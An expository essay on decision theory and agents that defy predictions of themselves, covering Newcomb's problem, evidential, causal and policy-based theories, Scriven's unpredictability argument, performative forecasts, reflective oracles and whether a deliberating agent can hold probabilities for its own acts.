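# Acausal decision theory and agents that may defy predictions of themselves

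## Prediction, policy and defiance: the basic cases

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual method is to estimate how well things would go if the agent took each option, and to recommend the option with the highest estimate. This method runs into trouble when another person, a machine, or the agent itself has forecast the choice. The forecast may influence the agent, the agent's character has usually influenced the forecast, and the agent may know about both influences.

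Suppose a machine predicts which of two buttons, left or right, a man called Bob will press. Its predictions are right 99 times in 100 when they are hidden from Bob. Now the researchers show him the prediction before he presses anything. Bob always presses the other button, so any prediction he sees turns out wrong. The case is adapted from the essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, which doesn't use buttons and in which Bob's rule also covers probabilities. He refrains from any act that someone gives a chance of 50 per cent or more, and performs any act given a lower chance.

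This can happen even if Bob follows a fixed rule and the researchers know everything about him, because the prediction is one of the things he reacts to.

Bob can also defy a prediction without the machine. Suppose he knows himself well, forms a belief about which button he will press, and then presses the other. This belief, his self-forecast, replaces the prediction on the screen. This version is harder to define because the word on the screen is fixed, whereas Bob can notice that he is about to press right and revise his forecast, and his rule then requires him to switch back to left. The essay also points out that Bob will never manage to defy himself if he cannot help forming an accurate forecast in the moment between intending and acting. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent should have such forecasts at all.

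### Response functions

An action is one choice on one occasion, such as pressing left. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each thing the agent might observe first, such as "press the button that the screen doesn't name". Bob follows this same policy every day, whether he presses left or right, so a researcher could know it perfectly and still be unable to show a correct prediction on the screen.

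A prediction here is a claim about the agent's action, and it matters a good deal whether the agent learns of it. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of work on predictions that alter what they predict, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) follow the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954) in distinguishing private predictions, which have no influence on the outcome, from public ones, which may have some. For public predictions, we can define a response function R, where R(x) is the outcome if the prediction is x. A public prediction x is correct exactly when x = R(x), in which case x is called a fixed point of R.

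With two buttons and no randomness there are only four response functions.

| Agent | Shown "left", presses | Shown "right", presses | Correct public predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | right | left | none |
| Compliant | left | right | "left" and "right" |
| Always left | left | left | "left" |
| Always right | right | right | "right" |

Bob is the contrary agent, which does the opposite of whatever it learns was predicted. The compliant agent does what it learns was predicted, so either prediction would come true if announced. Knowing the agent thoroughly therefore does not help a researcher choose between them, and announcing one amounts to picking what the agent does.

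The forecast about Bob is still wrong if it gives a probability instead of a flat prediction. Let x be the announced chance that he presses left. Under his rule, he does not press left if x is a half or more, so the true chance is 0. If x is below a half, he presses left, so the true chance is 1. The announced chance therefore never equals the true chance.

Agents who react less abruptly can leave room for several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, while depositors read the paper and decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example the resulting probability of a run is

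p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a published forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would be correct. A forecast of 30 per cent would be wrong, because publishing it would lower the chance of a run to 24.6 per cent. A newspaper that aims only for accuracy has no reason to print 10 per cent rather than 90, even though the choice matters to depositors.

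### Newcomb's problem

Unlike Bob, who sees the prediction and has only his desire to rebel at stake, the agent in the most discussed prediction case does not see the prediction and has a lot of money at stake. The philosopher Robert Nozick published this case in 1969 as Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. She knows all of this except what the prediction was.

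| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates two arguments from Nozick that both look valid. The first is that the agent should take one box, because the predictor most likely foresaw her choice, so she would most likely get the large sum by taking one box and only the small sum by taking both. The second is that she should take both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it holds.

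Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts 57 years of debate without a consensus and argues for two-boxing in versions of the problem that someone could build. Those versions don't require a near-perfect predictor. With the payoffs above and a predictor that identifies one-boxers and two-boxers equally well, the argument for one-boxing applies once accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

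In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Gary Drescher published in 2006, both boxes are see-through, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) specifies that the predictor put in the million if and only if it foresaw that she would leave the $1,000 behind upon seeing both boxes full.

An agent facing the opaque box can falsify the prediction only by luck, and about one in a hundred does. She does not know what the prediction was, so her policy cannot depend on it. When the boxes are transparent, she can infer the prediction from their contents, and if she sees two full boxes and takes both, she knows as she does it that the predictor was wrong about her. She can even adopt Bob's policy and do the opposite of what was predicted. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision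 Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider an agent who one-boxes if and only if the million is missing. A predictor that simply fills the box whenever it expects her to one-box will mispredict her every time, which contradicts the premise that it is accurate. Drescher's narrower wording avoids the contradiction because the prediction is only about what she would do on seeing a full box.

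### Three ways to value an option

The agent's action is A, her observations are O, her policy is π and the payoff is U. Three families of theory calculate the expected value of U under different suppositions.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the action a with the highest E(U | A = a, O = o).
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the action a with the highest E(U | do(A = a), O = o).
- Policy choice: choose the policy p with the highest E(U | do(π = p)).

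The first formula uses ordinary conditional probability, so the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that she had done a. The second uses do, an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from whatever normally determines it, so the change affects only things causally downstream. The third formula applies do to the policy and does not condition on the observation. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes matter, because an agent who chose among policies while still taking her observation as given would act much as before.

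Take Newcomb's problem with the 99 per cent predictor. Under EDT, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Two-boxing is evidence that it is empty:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So EDT recommends one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum, but their own probabilities give $990,000.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the agent's choice as having no effect on what is in the opaque box. If q is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes for every value of q. An agent who reasons this way is easy to predict, so she will usually find the opaque box empty.

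Under policy choice, the calculation starts with the agent's policy, because the predictor's forecast depends on it. The probability of a full box is 0.99 if the policy is to one-box and 0.01 if it is to two-box. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so the recommendation is to take one box.

EDT and policy choice assign the same values here, but they recommend different actions in the transparent version. An agent who already sees the million learns nothing further about it from her own action, so EDT, like CDT, compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and recommends taking both boxes. Policy choice compares whole rules. Always taking both boxes is worth $11,000, because the million will be there only when the predictor errs. The rule "leave the thousand if the million is there, take it if not" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Policy choice therefore recommends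 the second rule, even though it requires an agent who sees the million to leave behind $1,000 that she can also see.

Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor is rewarding irrational people, and that a rational person should not envy their method. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a predicted action, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the reward by being an agent who predictably takes one box. This reply has some force as a point about fairness, but it does not show that leaving the money is rational for an agent who can already see it. A defender of CDT can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about who ends up rich and still reject that conclusion.

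Policy choice has more than one version because "setting the policy" can mean different things. Yudkowsky and Soares mean changing the output of a mathematical function wherever it is computed, and they say in a note that they prefer to have the agent choose whole policies. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish this from a simpler reading, in which the agent intervenes on her own policy as a physical fact. On either reading, the agent one-boxes in both of Newcomb's problems.

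### Two senses of "acausal"

Whether the box contains the million depends on what kind of chooser the agent is, but CDT gives that dependence no weight. Writers call the dependence acausal, a word they use in two senses.

In the loose sense, a dependence is acausal when an outcome depends on the agent's policy other than through the effects of her action. Yudkowsky and Soares use the broader term "subjunctive dependence", which includes causal dependence as a special case. They illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can infer what is on the other. A predictor with a good model of the agent resembles the second calculator. Coincidence does not qualify, so if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink had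 the Paris one been green. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a general method for discovering such dependences from observation and experiment.

The technical sense of "acausal" belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief that replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them (or something more general) and judges each policy by its worst case. The theory is motivated partly by dissatisfaction with older ones. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that CDT and EDT both get the causal structure of Newcomb's problem wrong. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a belief function, which assigns to each policy the set of distributions over histories (sequences of actions and observations) that might result. In *belief functions and decision theory*, a hypothesis is causal if it comes from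 a set of environments that respond to the agent's actions. An acausal hypothesis need only meet the general conditions on hypotheses, so outcomes may depend on the policy in any way those conditions allow.

The conditions are loose, but one of them requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future make little difference now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this allows a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will one-box for the next hundred rounds, but rules out one that requires her to one-box forever, because a single lapse, however remote, would then leave today's box empty.

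The two senses classify problems differently. An ordinary world that responds only to actions can satisfy the technical definition without being acausal in the loose sense. The transparent Newcomb problem is acausal in the loose sense however good the predictor is, but it needs the full technical class only when the predictor is perfect. If the predictor sometimes errs, a narrower class called pseudocausal is enough. In this class, the agent affects the world only by making some predicted histories inconsistent with her actions. "Acausal dependence" uses the loose sense, and "acausal hypothesis" uses the technical one.

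### Three questions about a predicted choice

Whether a correct public prediction of an agent exists depends only on the agent's response function, not on what is rational. Bob's response function allows no correct public prediction, and the compliant agent's allows two.

An agent's response function does not determine what she should believe about her own choice. The compliant agent could hold either self-forecast and be right. Bob would be wrong if he were certain of either one, but it remains open whether he should hold some intermediate degree of belief, or none.

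The theories also differ on what an agent should expect if she departs from the prediction. Suppose, in the opaque problem, that she is correctly certain she will one-box and thinks the box is 99 per cent likely to be full. To compare her options, she still needs an expected value for two-boxing. EDT does not define one, because its formula conditions on an event to which she gives probability zero. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, she then one-boxes by default, and would have two-boxed if she had been certain of two-boxing. Under CDT, the contents of the box stay fixed, so two-boxing is worth $991,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing. Under policy choice, the prediction varies with her choice, so two-boxing is worth $11,000.

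## Whether a forecast told to a contrary agent can be right

Nobody can show Bob a correct prediction of which button he will press, but a researcher could make one and keep it to herself. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that Bob can defy even a secret prediction if he can work out what it will be.

### Secret predictions and the time to make them

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) assumes that the agent is rational and gains more from falsifying the prediction than he could lose by taking a worse option. The agent also knows the predictor's data and can calculate whatever they imply about his choice before he makes it. Suppose the data correctly imply that he will press left. He derives "left", realises that the predictor has done so too, and presses right. This contradicts the supposition, so the data must imply either a false prediction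 or none at all.

Bob can defy the predictor even if she works out "left" and then switches to "right" because she knows he is contrary. He can follow that reasoning too, and he defies whatever prediction she finally settles on. She might guess correctly, but Scriven doesn't count a guess as a prediction unless she has grounds for confidence in it. Scriven does accept one limit on defiance. If one researcher predicts left and another predicts right, Bob's choice will make one of them correct. An agent with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions.

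The best-known reply, Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), points out that Scriven's argument requires both the predictor and the agent to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, her failure shows only that she was badly equipped. If the agent runs out of time, he never discovers the prediction he was going to defy. But she has to calculate what he will do, and he has to calculate what she will conclude, so each calculation has to include the other.

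Suppose that following the other party's reasoning always takes at least one step more than the other party has available. If Bob has 1,000 steps, a predictor with 1,001 can follow his reasoning to the end. Bob would then need 1,002 steps to duplicate her work, and if he had them, she would need 1,003, so they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, Bob doesn't learn what she predicted, and she gets him right. If she doesn't finish, she has to guess.

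Lewis and Richardson call Scriven's hidden assumption the Compatibility Premise, and they think an ambiguity makes it easy to miss. For any agent there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish her prediction, and for any predictor there could be an agent with enough to duplicate her work. It doesn't follow that there could be a predictor and an agent who both finish when facing each other, as the premise requires. Lewis and Richardson concede that every predictor could meet an agent who defeats her, but this is weaker than Scriven's intended conclusion that a single agent could defeat every predictor.

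Scriven could instead let the agent delay his choice until he has finished calculating, however long that takes. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say no one could do even in principle.

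They say they can find no reason to accept the premise, and they treat the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. This doesn't prove the premise false, but it is enough to show a gap in his proof. It doesn't help a researcher who has to announce her prediction, because Bob can read the screen without calculating anything. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) concentrates on announced predictions for this reason. However fast the predictor is, the announcement comes before the action and helps cause it.

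### Forecasts that an agent would be wrong to believe

Donald MacKay, who wrote papers on free choice from 1960 onwards, found a difficulty that arises even if the agent isn't contrary. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a woman's brain and of how it will develop until she decides whether to take the train tomorrow. MacKay assumes that a change in her beliefs involves a change in her brain. If she came to believe the description, her brain would no longer match it, so she would be wrong to believe it. The scientist could write a second description that allows for the effect of her believing it. But that description would be accurate only if she believed it, so she would not be wrong to reject it. Neither description is one she would be right to believe and wrong to reject.

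Scriven distinguishes this from his own argument by saying that MacKay's concerns what the agent can believe, while his concerns what an observer can infer. MacKay's argument is strongest for forecasts detailed enough to include the brain state that constitutes the belief. It is much weaker for a forecast like "she will take the train". If she takes the train whether or not she believes the forecast, she would be right to believe it and wrong to reject it, even though believing it changes her brain a little. (Whether someone who is still deliberating should have beliefs about her own choice is a separate dispute.)

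In 1968 Alvin Goldman described a "book of life", a complete and accurate account of everything a person does. He argued that in some deterministic worlds a person could read his own book without making it false. The book's writer would have to allow for the reader's reaction to each passage. For example, a man who reads that he will have tea at four may be happy to do so. Every passage he reads in time to act on it must be a fixed point of his response function. Goldman's example therefore counts against the claim that nobody could read a true account of his own future. It doesn't show that Bob could read his own book, because he would make it false at the first mention of buttons unless he read that page too late to act on it or forgot it.

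### Whether the paradox conflicts with determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time together fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew both and could therefore foresee the whole future. Philosophers call the conflict between such an intelligence and a contrary agent the paradox of predictability. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst replaces the agent with a box that has a red light and a green light. Someone feeds in a forecast of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. Such a box is easy to build from ordinary deterministic parts. If Laplace's intelligence lives in the same universe and has to give the box its forecast, either the intelligence is wrong or the box malfunctions.

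Scriven uses an experiment on himself to argue that a person can be this contrary even in a deterministic world, against the suspicion that anyone who was fully understood would have to do as predicted. A predictor who knows little about him guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the one an all-knowing predictor would have announced, so the chance that none match in ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Scriven concludes that he can defy even an all-knowing predictor's announcement. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) asks whether you could make it your policy to defy any forecast you hear, and expects most people to say that they could and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out.

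*Does deliberation limit prediction?* reduces the conflict to three assumptions that cannot all be true. One process predicts every process accurately, a second always does something other than what it is told it will do, and the second receives its prediction from the first. The essay compares this with other puzzles about self-reference. In the grandfather paradox, people usually drop the assumption of defiance and say that the time traveller cannot kill his grandfather. In the halting problem, they drop the assumption of a universal predictor, because no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Dropping the universal predictor suits Bob's case better, since nobody doubts that he can press the other button.

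Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that determinism guarantees only one of two kinds of predictability. An observer outside the universe could correctly forecast that the intelligence will announce "red" and that the box will then turn on its green light. The box can't react to this forecast because the forecast is not an event in the box's world. The intelligence can't correctly announce "green", because the box would then show red. A silent colleague behind the screen is in nearly as good a position as the outside observer. She can predict Bob every time if she knows what he will be shown and he can't find out what she thinks.

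Ismael adds that determinism doesn't guarantee anyone inside the universe the information that Laplace's intelligence needs. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events implies nothing about the next moment unless the list is complete, because an unlisted object might exert a force. An observer inside the world can keep adding to the list but can never establish that it is complete. In special relativity, influences can reach the agent between the forecast and the action from places too distant for any signal from them to have reached the forecaster by the time she spoke.

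Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that one can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. Dorst objects more specifically that the intelligence might correctly guess, without knowing, that its list is complete, and then calculate the colour of the light without error. Its forecast should be right, yet the box will still falsify it. So something must have gone wrong with the guess or the calculation, and Ismael's argument about what one can know doesn't explain why. Dorst thinks the distinction between inside and outside doesn't explain it either, because it identifies when the paradox arises but not why a well-informed intelligence and a working box can't meet.

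Dorst's own explanation relies on a view of laws associated with David Hume, on which laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens and do not make things happen. Those events include the announcement and the light, so by announcing a forecast the intelligence helps to determine what the laws are, and the box ensures that the intelligence was wrong about them. Dorst accepts that this works only if facts about the future do not yet exist, which he admits appears to conflict with some of the best physical theories. That is a serious drawback, especially as he also grants that logic alone rules out the meeting and that no further explanation is required.

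The impossibility of such self-prediction doesn't make determinism contradict itself, though Takács draws that much stronger conclusion. In a world whose laws make the intelligence announce "red" and then make the box show green, everything is determined and the announcement is false, but there is no contradiction. There would be one only if the announcement also had to be true, which determinism doesn't require. So the distinction between inside and outside does remove the conflict with determinism. Dorst's question remains, but it becomes one about what laws are and why certain lucky guesses never occur, which a person deciding what to tell Bob doesn't need to answer.

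### Published forecasts that allow for the reaction

Most audiences are less contrary than Bob. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a forecaster can sometimes publish a correct forecast even though people will react to it, and Herbert Simon showed the same that year. Simon considered elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. The pollster needs to publish a number that will be right after voters have reacted to it.

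Some published forecast will be correct whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. Let p be the published share of the vote and R(p) the share that the candidate then receives, both between 0 and 1. The result exceeds the forecast by R(p) − p. This difference can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because R(p) is always between 0 and 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p, and that p is a correct forecast. If the forecast consists of several numbers, such as the shares of several parties, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

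Suppose the voters favour the underdog strongly and the reaction is

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

If the pollster forecasts that the candidate will get no votes, the candidate gets 90 per cent, and if she forecasts 100 per cent, the candidate gets 10 per cent. A forecast of p produces a vote of 0.9 − 0.8p. The forecast is right when p = 0.9 − 0.8p, and the only solution is p = 0.5, or 50 per cent.

If a pollster ignored the reaction and published 90 per cent, the result would be 18 per cent. If she then published 18, the result would be 75.6, and publishing that would produce 29.52. Each correction overshoots 50, but the error shrinks by a fifth every time, so her forecasts would gradually approach 50. With the more extreme reaction R(p) = 1 − p, she would alternate between 90 and 10 forever, even though a forecast of 50 would have been correct. She can avoid this if she knows the reaction in advance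 and solves R(p) = p before publishing.

Scriven objects that real reactions may not be continuous, particularly at 50 per cent, where the forecast changes from "she will lose" to "she will win". Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote, but a tenth of the electorate will abandon her if the published forecast has her winning. Any forecast above 50 per cent then produces 45, and any other forecast produces 55, so no forecast is correct. If only 3 per cent of the electorate would abandon her, a forecast of 52 per cent would be correct, because she would still have a majority. Scriven adds that Simon's pollster must know how the voters would have voted without the forecast and how they react to it, while the voters know neither. A contrary voter who was rich enough could find out both and upset the result.

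Bob's rule has the same kind of jump at one half, where his chance of pressing left drops from 1 to 0 without passing through any value in between. He can have a correct forecast again if he sometimes randomises. Suppose his chance of pressing left falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announced chance rises from 0.49 to 0.51. In that range

R(p) = (0.51 − p) / 0.02,

which equals p at exactly one half. He could also keep his old rule everywhere else and toss a coin when someone announces exactly one half. In both cases "one half" is a correct forecast, provided that nobody can predict the coin.

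Scriven claims that a contrary agent can defy statistical forecasts as easily as definite ones. He suggests that an agent who is expected to choose from some group of options r per cent of the time should choose from it (100 − r) per cent of the time. This works for every forecast except 50 per cent, which the rule makes correct. By the argument about continuous reactions, any agent who defies every possible probability must have a jump somewhere in his response. This doesn't affect Scriven's main conclusion, which is about predicting exactly which option the agent will choose. Someone who correctly gives Bob an even chance of pressing left still can't tell which button he will press.

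### Programs that ask about themselves

The contrary agent doesn't have to be a person. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") to mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and build the road to make it wrong. They find a similar problem in rock-paper-scissors if each player wants to win and can guess the other's next move more than a third of the time. Game theorists deal with this by looking for equilibria, in which players may randomise.

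Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, apply this idea to programs. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer in general. A program can send a reflective oracle the text of any program, including its own, and a number p, and ask whether that program prints 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that always stop and print either 0 or 1, the oracle works as follows:

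- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds make all its answers consistent.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If its probability of printing 1 were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always print 0, so the probability would be zero. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always print 1, so the probability would be one. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle answers yes half the time.

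An oracle that had to give a definite answer every time would fail on this program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano nevertheless proved that a reflective oracle with consistent answers exists, using a generalization of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem that allows a range of values at a single point. Their proof does not show that an ordinary program could produce all of those answers.

A program might try to defeat the oracle by asking whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 0.49 and whether it is above 0.51. If the answers are yes and then no, it treats the probability as close to one half and prints 1 to make that estimate wrong. It prints 0 if both answers are yes, and 1 if the first answer is no. This doesn't defeat the oracle either, because it only moves the point at which the oracle randomises. The oracle answers yes to the second question 49 per cent of the time, so the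 program prints 1 with probability exactly 0.51.

The oracle can do this because it answers only yes or no. If it had to tell the program the exact probability, a program with Bob's original rule would defy it just as Bob defies the researchers.

### Choosing which correct forecast to tell

A forecaster may have nothing correct to announce to a contrary agent, but if the agent is compliant, she can choose among forecasts that would each come true if announced. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a forecaster can use this choice to control the agent. Suppose a customer does whatever a lender forecasts about her. Either "you will take the loan" or "you will not take the loan" would come true if announced, so the lender announces the first and gets the sale. The forecast is accurate, so checking the lender's record would reveal no errors.

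The predictor's influence can matter even if she doesn't understand it, as with the newspaper that forecasts a bank run. Ismael gives a purer example. If someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct, so it can pick the answer whose side effects it prefers.

Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent also has some control, because a predictor who wants to be accurate can choose only among the fixed points of the agent's responses, and the agent determines those responses. If the customer goes along with the forecast she likes and defies the one she doesn't, she will refuse the loan whatever the lender says, so the only accurate forecast is "you will not take the loan."

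A group of people can get similar protection without planning it. If a higher forecast always makes the event less likely, as with the underdog voters, R(p) falls as p rises, so the two are equal for at most one forecast. The pollster in that example must publish 50 per cent to be right, whichever candidate she supports.

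## The view that a deliberating agent should not forecast its own choice

A researcher can hide her forecast from Bob, but he will know any forecast he makes himself. Some philosophers think he shouldn't forecast his own choice, at least while he is still deciding. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent has no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between, and Isaac Levi later defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If someone is deciding which of two buttons to press and is free to press either, it seems odd to ask her how likely she is to press the left one.

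In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that she gives them no probabilities at all. Bob can think he is 70 per cent likely to press left while deliberating under the weak thesis, but not under the strong one.

Levi applies the thesis only to the choice an agent is making now, and lets her predict her later choices as she would predict anyone else's. A game that Rabinowicz describes shows why Levi needs this limit. The first player can stop at once, which gives both players $9, or pass the move to the second player. The second player can stop, which gives both players nothing, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between $10 each and nothing for either. Even if she is sure that the move will come back to her, passing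 is worth more than $9 only if she is more than 90 per cent likely to take the $10 at the end. She couldn't work out whether passing is worth more if she had no view about her own last move.

The strong thesis also removes some probabilities that aren't about acts. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem an agent thinks the opaque box is 99 per cent likely to be full if she takes one box and 1 per cent likely if she takes both. If she also gives the box a 25.5 per cent chance of being full overall, her probability x of taking one box has to satisfy

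0.255 = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x),

so x is 25 per cent. If she may not have a probability for her act, she may not have one for the million either.

### Psychological, conceptual and normative versions

As a claim about psychology, the thesis is that people can't forecast a choice while they are making it, which is hard to believe. Howard Sobel remarked to Rabinowicz that if someone interrupts us and asks what we are going to do, we usually find that we already had an opinion. An agent may also have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, and she doesn't lose it when she starts to deliberate. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender could divide the mind into modules, with the forecast kept in the module that forms beliefs, where the module that makes choices couldn't use it.

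The conceptual version concerns what a degree of belief is. In 1926 Frank Ramsey defined an agent's degrees of belief by the bets she is willing to take. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that this definition gives her no degree of belief about whether she will perform an act she is now considering. They compare Ramsey's model to a row of switches that she can set as she likes. She uses each switch to accept or refuse a bet, and the settings reveal what she believes about everything else. A bet on one of the settings only adds a reward for choosing it, so it doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to choose it.

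On the normative version, an agent may be able to forecast her choice but should not do so, or should not let the forecast guide her. Levi's later position is close to this. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he denies that he ever meant to show that probabilities for one's own acts are contradictory. An agent could have them, but he thinks they would be useless to her in deciding.

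### The betting argument

To measure how strongly someone believes that it will rain, we can find the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the price is 30 cents, her degree of belief is 30 per cent. This works because owning the ticket has no effect on the weather.

Suppose she has a choice between act A, which is worth $10 to her, and act B, which is worth $10.50. She expects to do B and thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that she will do A. If the price she would pay for a bet matched this belief, she would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she does A. But once she holds the ticket, A is worth $11 to her. If she buys it for p dollars and does A, she gets 11 − p dollars, whereas if she refuses it and does B, she gets $10.50. She should therefore buy the ticket at any price below 50 cents and then do A, which she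 had not expected to do.

The 50 cents comes from the payoffs alone, as the $1 on the ticket minus the 50 cents by which B was better. She would pay up to $1.50 for a ticket paying $2, so the ratio of price to payout would rise from a half to three quarters even though her prior beliefs were the same. If asked to sell the $1 ticket instead, she should accept any price above zero, since she can do B and never have to pay. No single price is fair to both sides, and none of these prices is 5 cents. Spohn concludes that probabilities for one's own present acts don't exist, because nothing in the agent's betting corresponds to them.

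Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning assumes she is sure to do A once she has bought the ticket. If she might absent-mindedly do B anyway, a 40-cent ticket is worth buying only if she is more than 80 per cent likely to do A. If an agent is certain that she will always do what is best, and can work out what that is, she is already certain of her choice, so Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would depend on denying the weak one.

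A more cautious version of the argument says only that the offer makes A more likely than it was before. Rabinowicz answers that this would also rule out forecasts of what the agent will do next week, because she would still hold a ticket bought today. If she forgot the ticket as soon as she bought it, the bet wouldn't affect her incentives next week. But she has no time to forget it if she is choosing at the same moment as she bets, so Rabinowicz grants that she has no ordinary betting rate for her present acts.

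Rabinowicz doesn't grant that a deliberating agent has no degree of belief about her own possible actions. Even with ordinary events, the offer of a bet can change what someone believes, because the person offering it may know something, but we don't infer that there was no belief before the offer. Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal the agent's belief. She agrees to trade a ticket that pays $1 if she does A, at a stated price, and the other party will decide whether she buys or sells. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no extra reason for or against doing A. Suppose she gives A a 5 per cent chance. At 5 cents, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At 10 cents she would expect to lose 5 cents if she had to buy, and at 1 cent she would expect to lose 4 cents if she had to sell. If she judges the agreement by its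 worst case, she will therefore accept it only at 5 cents. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, and that a different rule for choosing under uncertainty would have her refuse.

The betting argument therefore succeeds only if a degree of belief is nothing more than a disposition to bet. Liu and Price describe a simple way to avoid the argument's conclusion. They give the agent a digital assistant that estimates her next act from her past behaviour, and they count its estimates as hers wherever her own betting supplies none. The combined system has probabilities for its present acts, but one could dispute whether it is still a single deliberating agent.

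Spohn argues more simply that these probabilities have no use, because an agent picks the act she likes best however likely she is to pick it. Rabinowicz answers that she can save time by not thinking hard about options she is unlikely to take. Spohn replied that this belongs to a theory of how people deliberate, and that decision theory is not such a theory. That seems a fair answer to the point about saving time, but it doesn't address another of Rabinowicz's examples, the absent-minded driver. The driver wants to take the second of two identical exits, but at each one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. To decide whether to turn off, she needs to know how likely it is that this is the second exit, which depends on how likely she is to drive past the first. Since she reasons the same way at both exits, that is also the probability that she will drive on now.

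### Levi's argument

Levi starts from the view that if an agent has completely ruled out doing A, then A is not an option for her, even if she has the power to do it and thinks it would be better.

Suppose the two acts are the same, with B worth 50 cents more, but the ticket now pays $1 if she does B. She can buy the ticket at any price up to $1 and do B, and be no worse off than if she had done B without it. So her betting rate for B is 1. If betting rates are degrees of belief, she is certain that she will do B and has ruled out A, so A is not an option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options an agent ever has are the best ones. The advice to choose the best option would then never exclude anything. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice must sometimes exclude something, so he gives up probabilities for acts, or at least for acts the agent is using those probabilities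 to evaluate.

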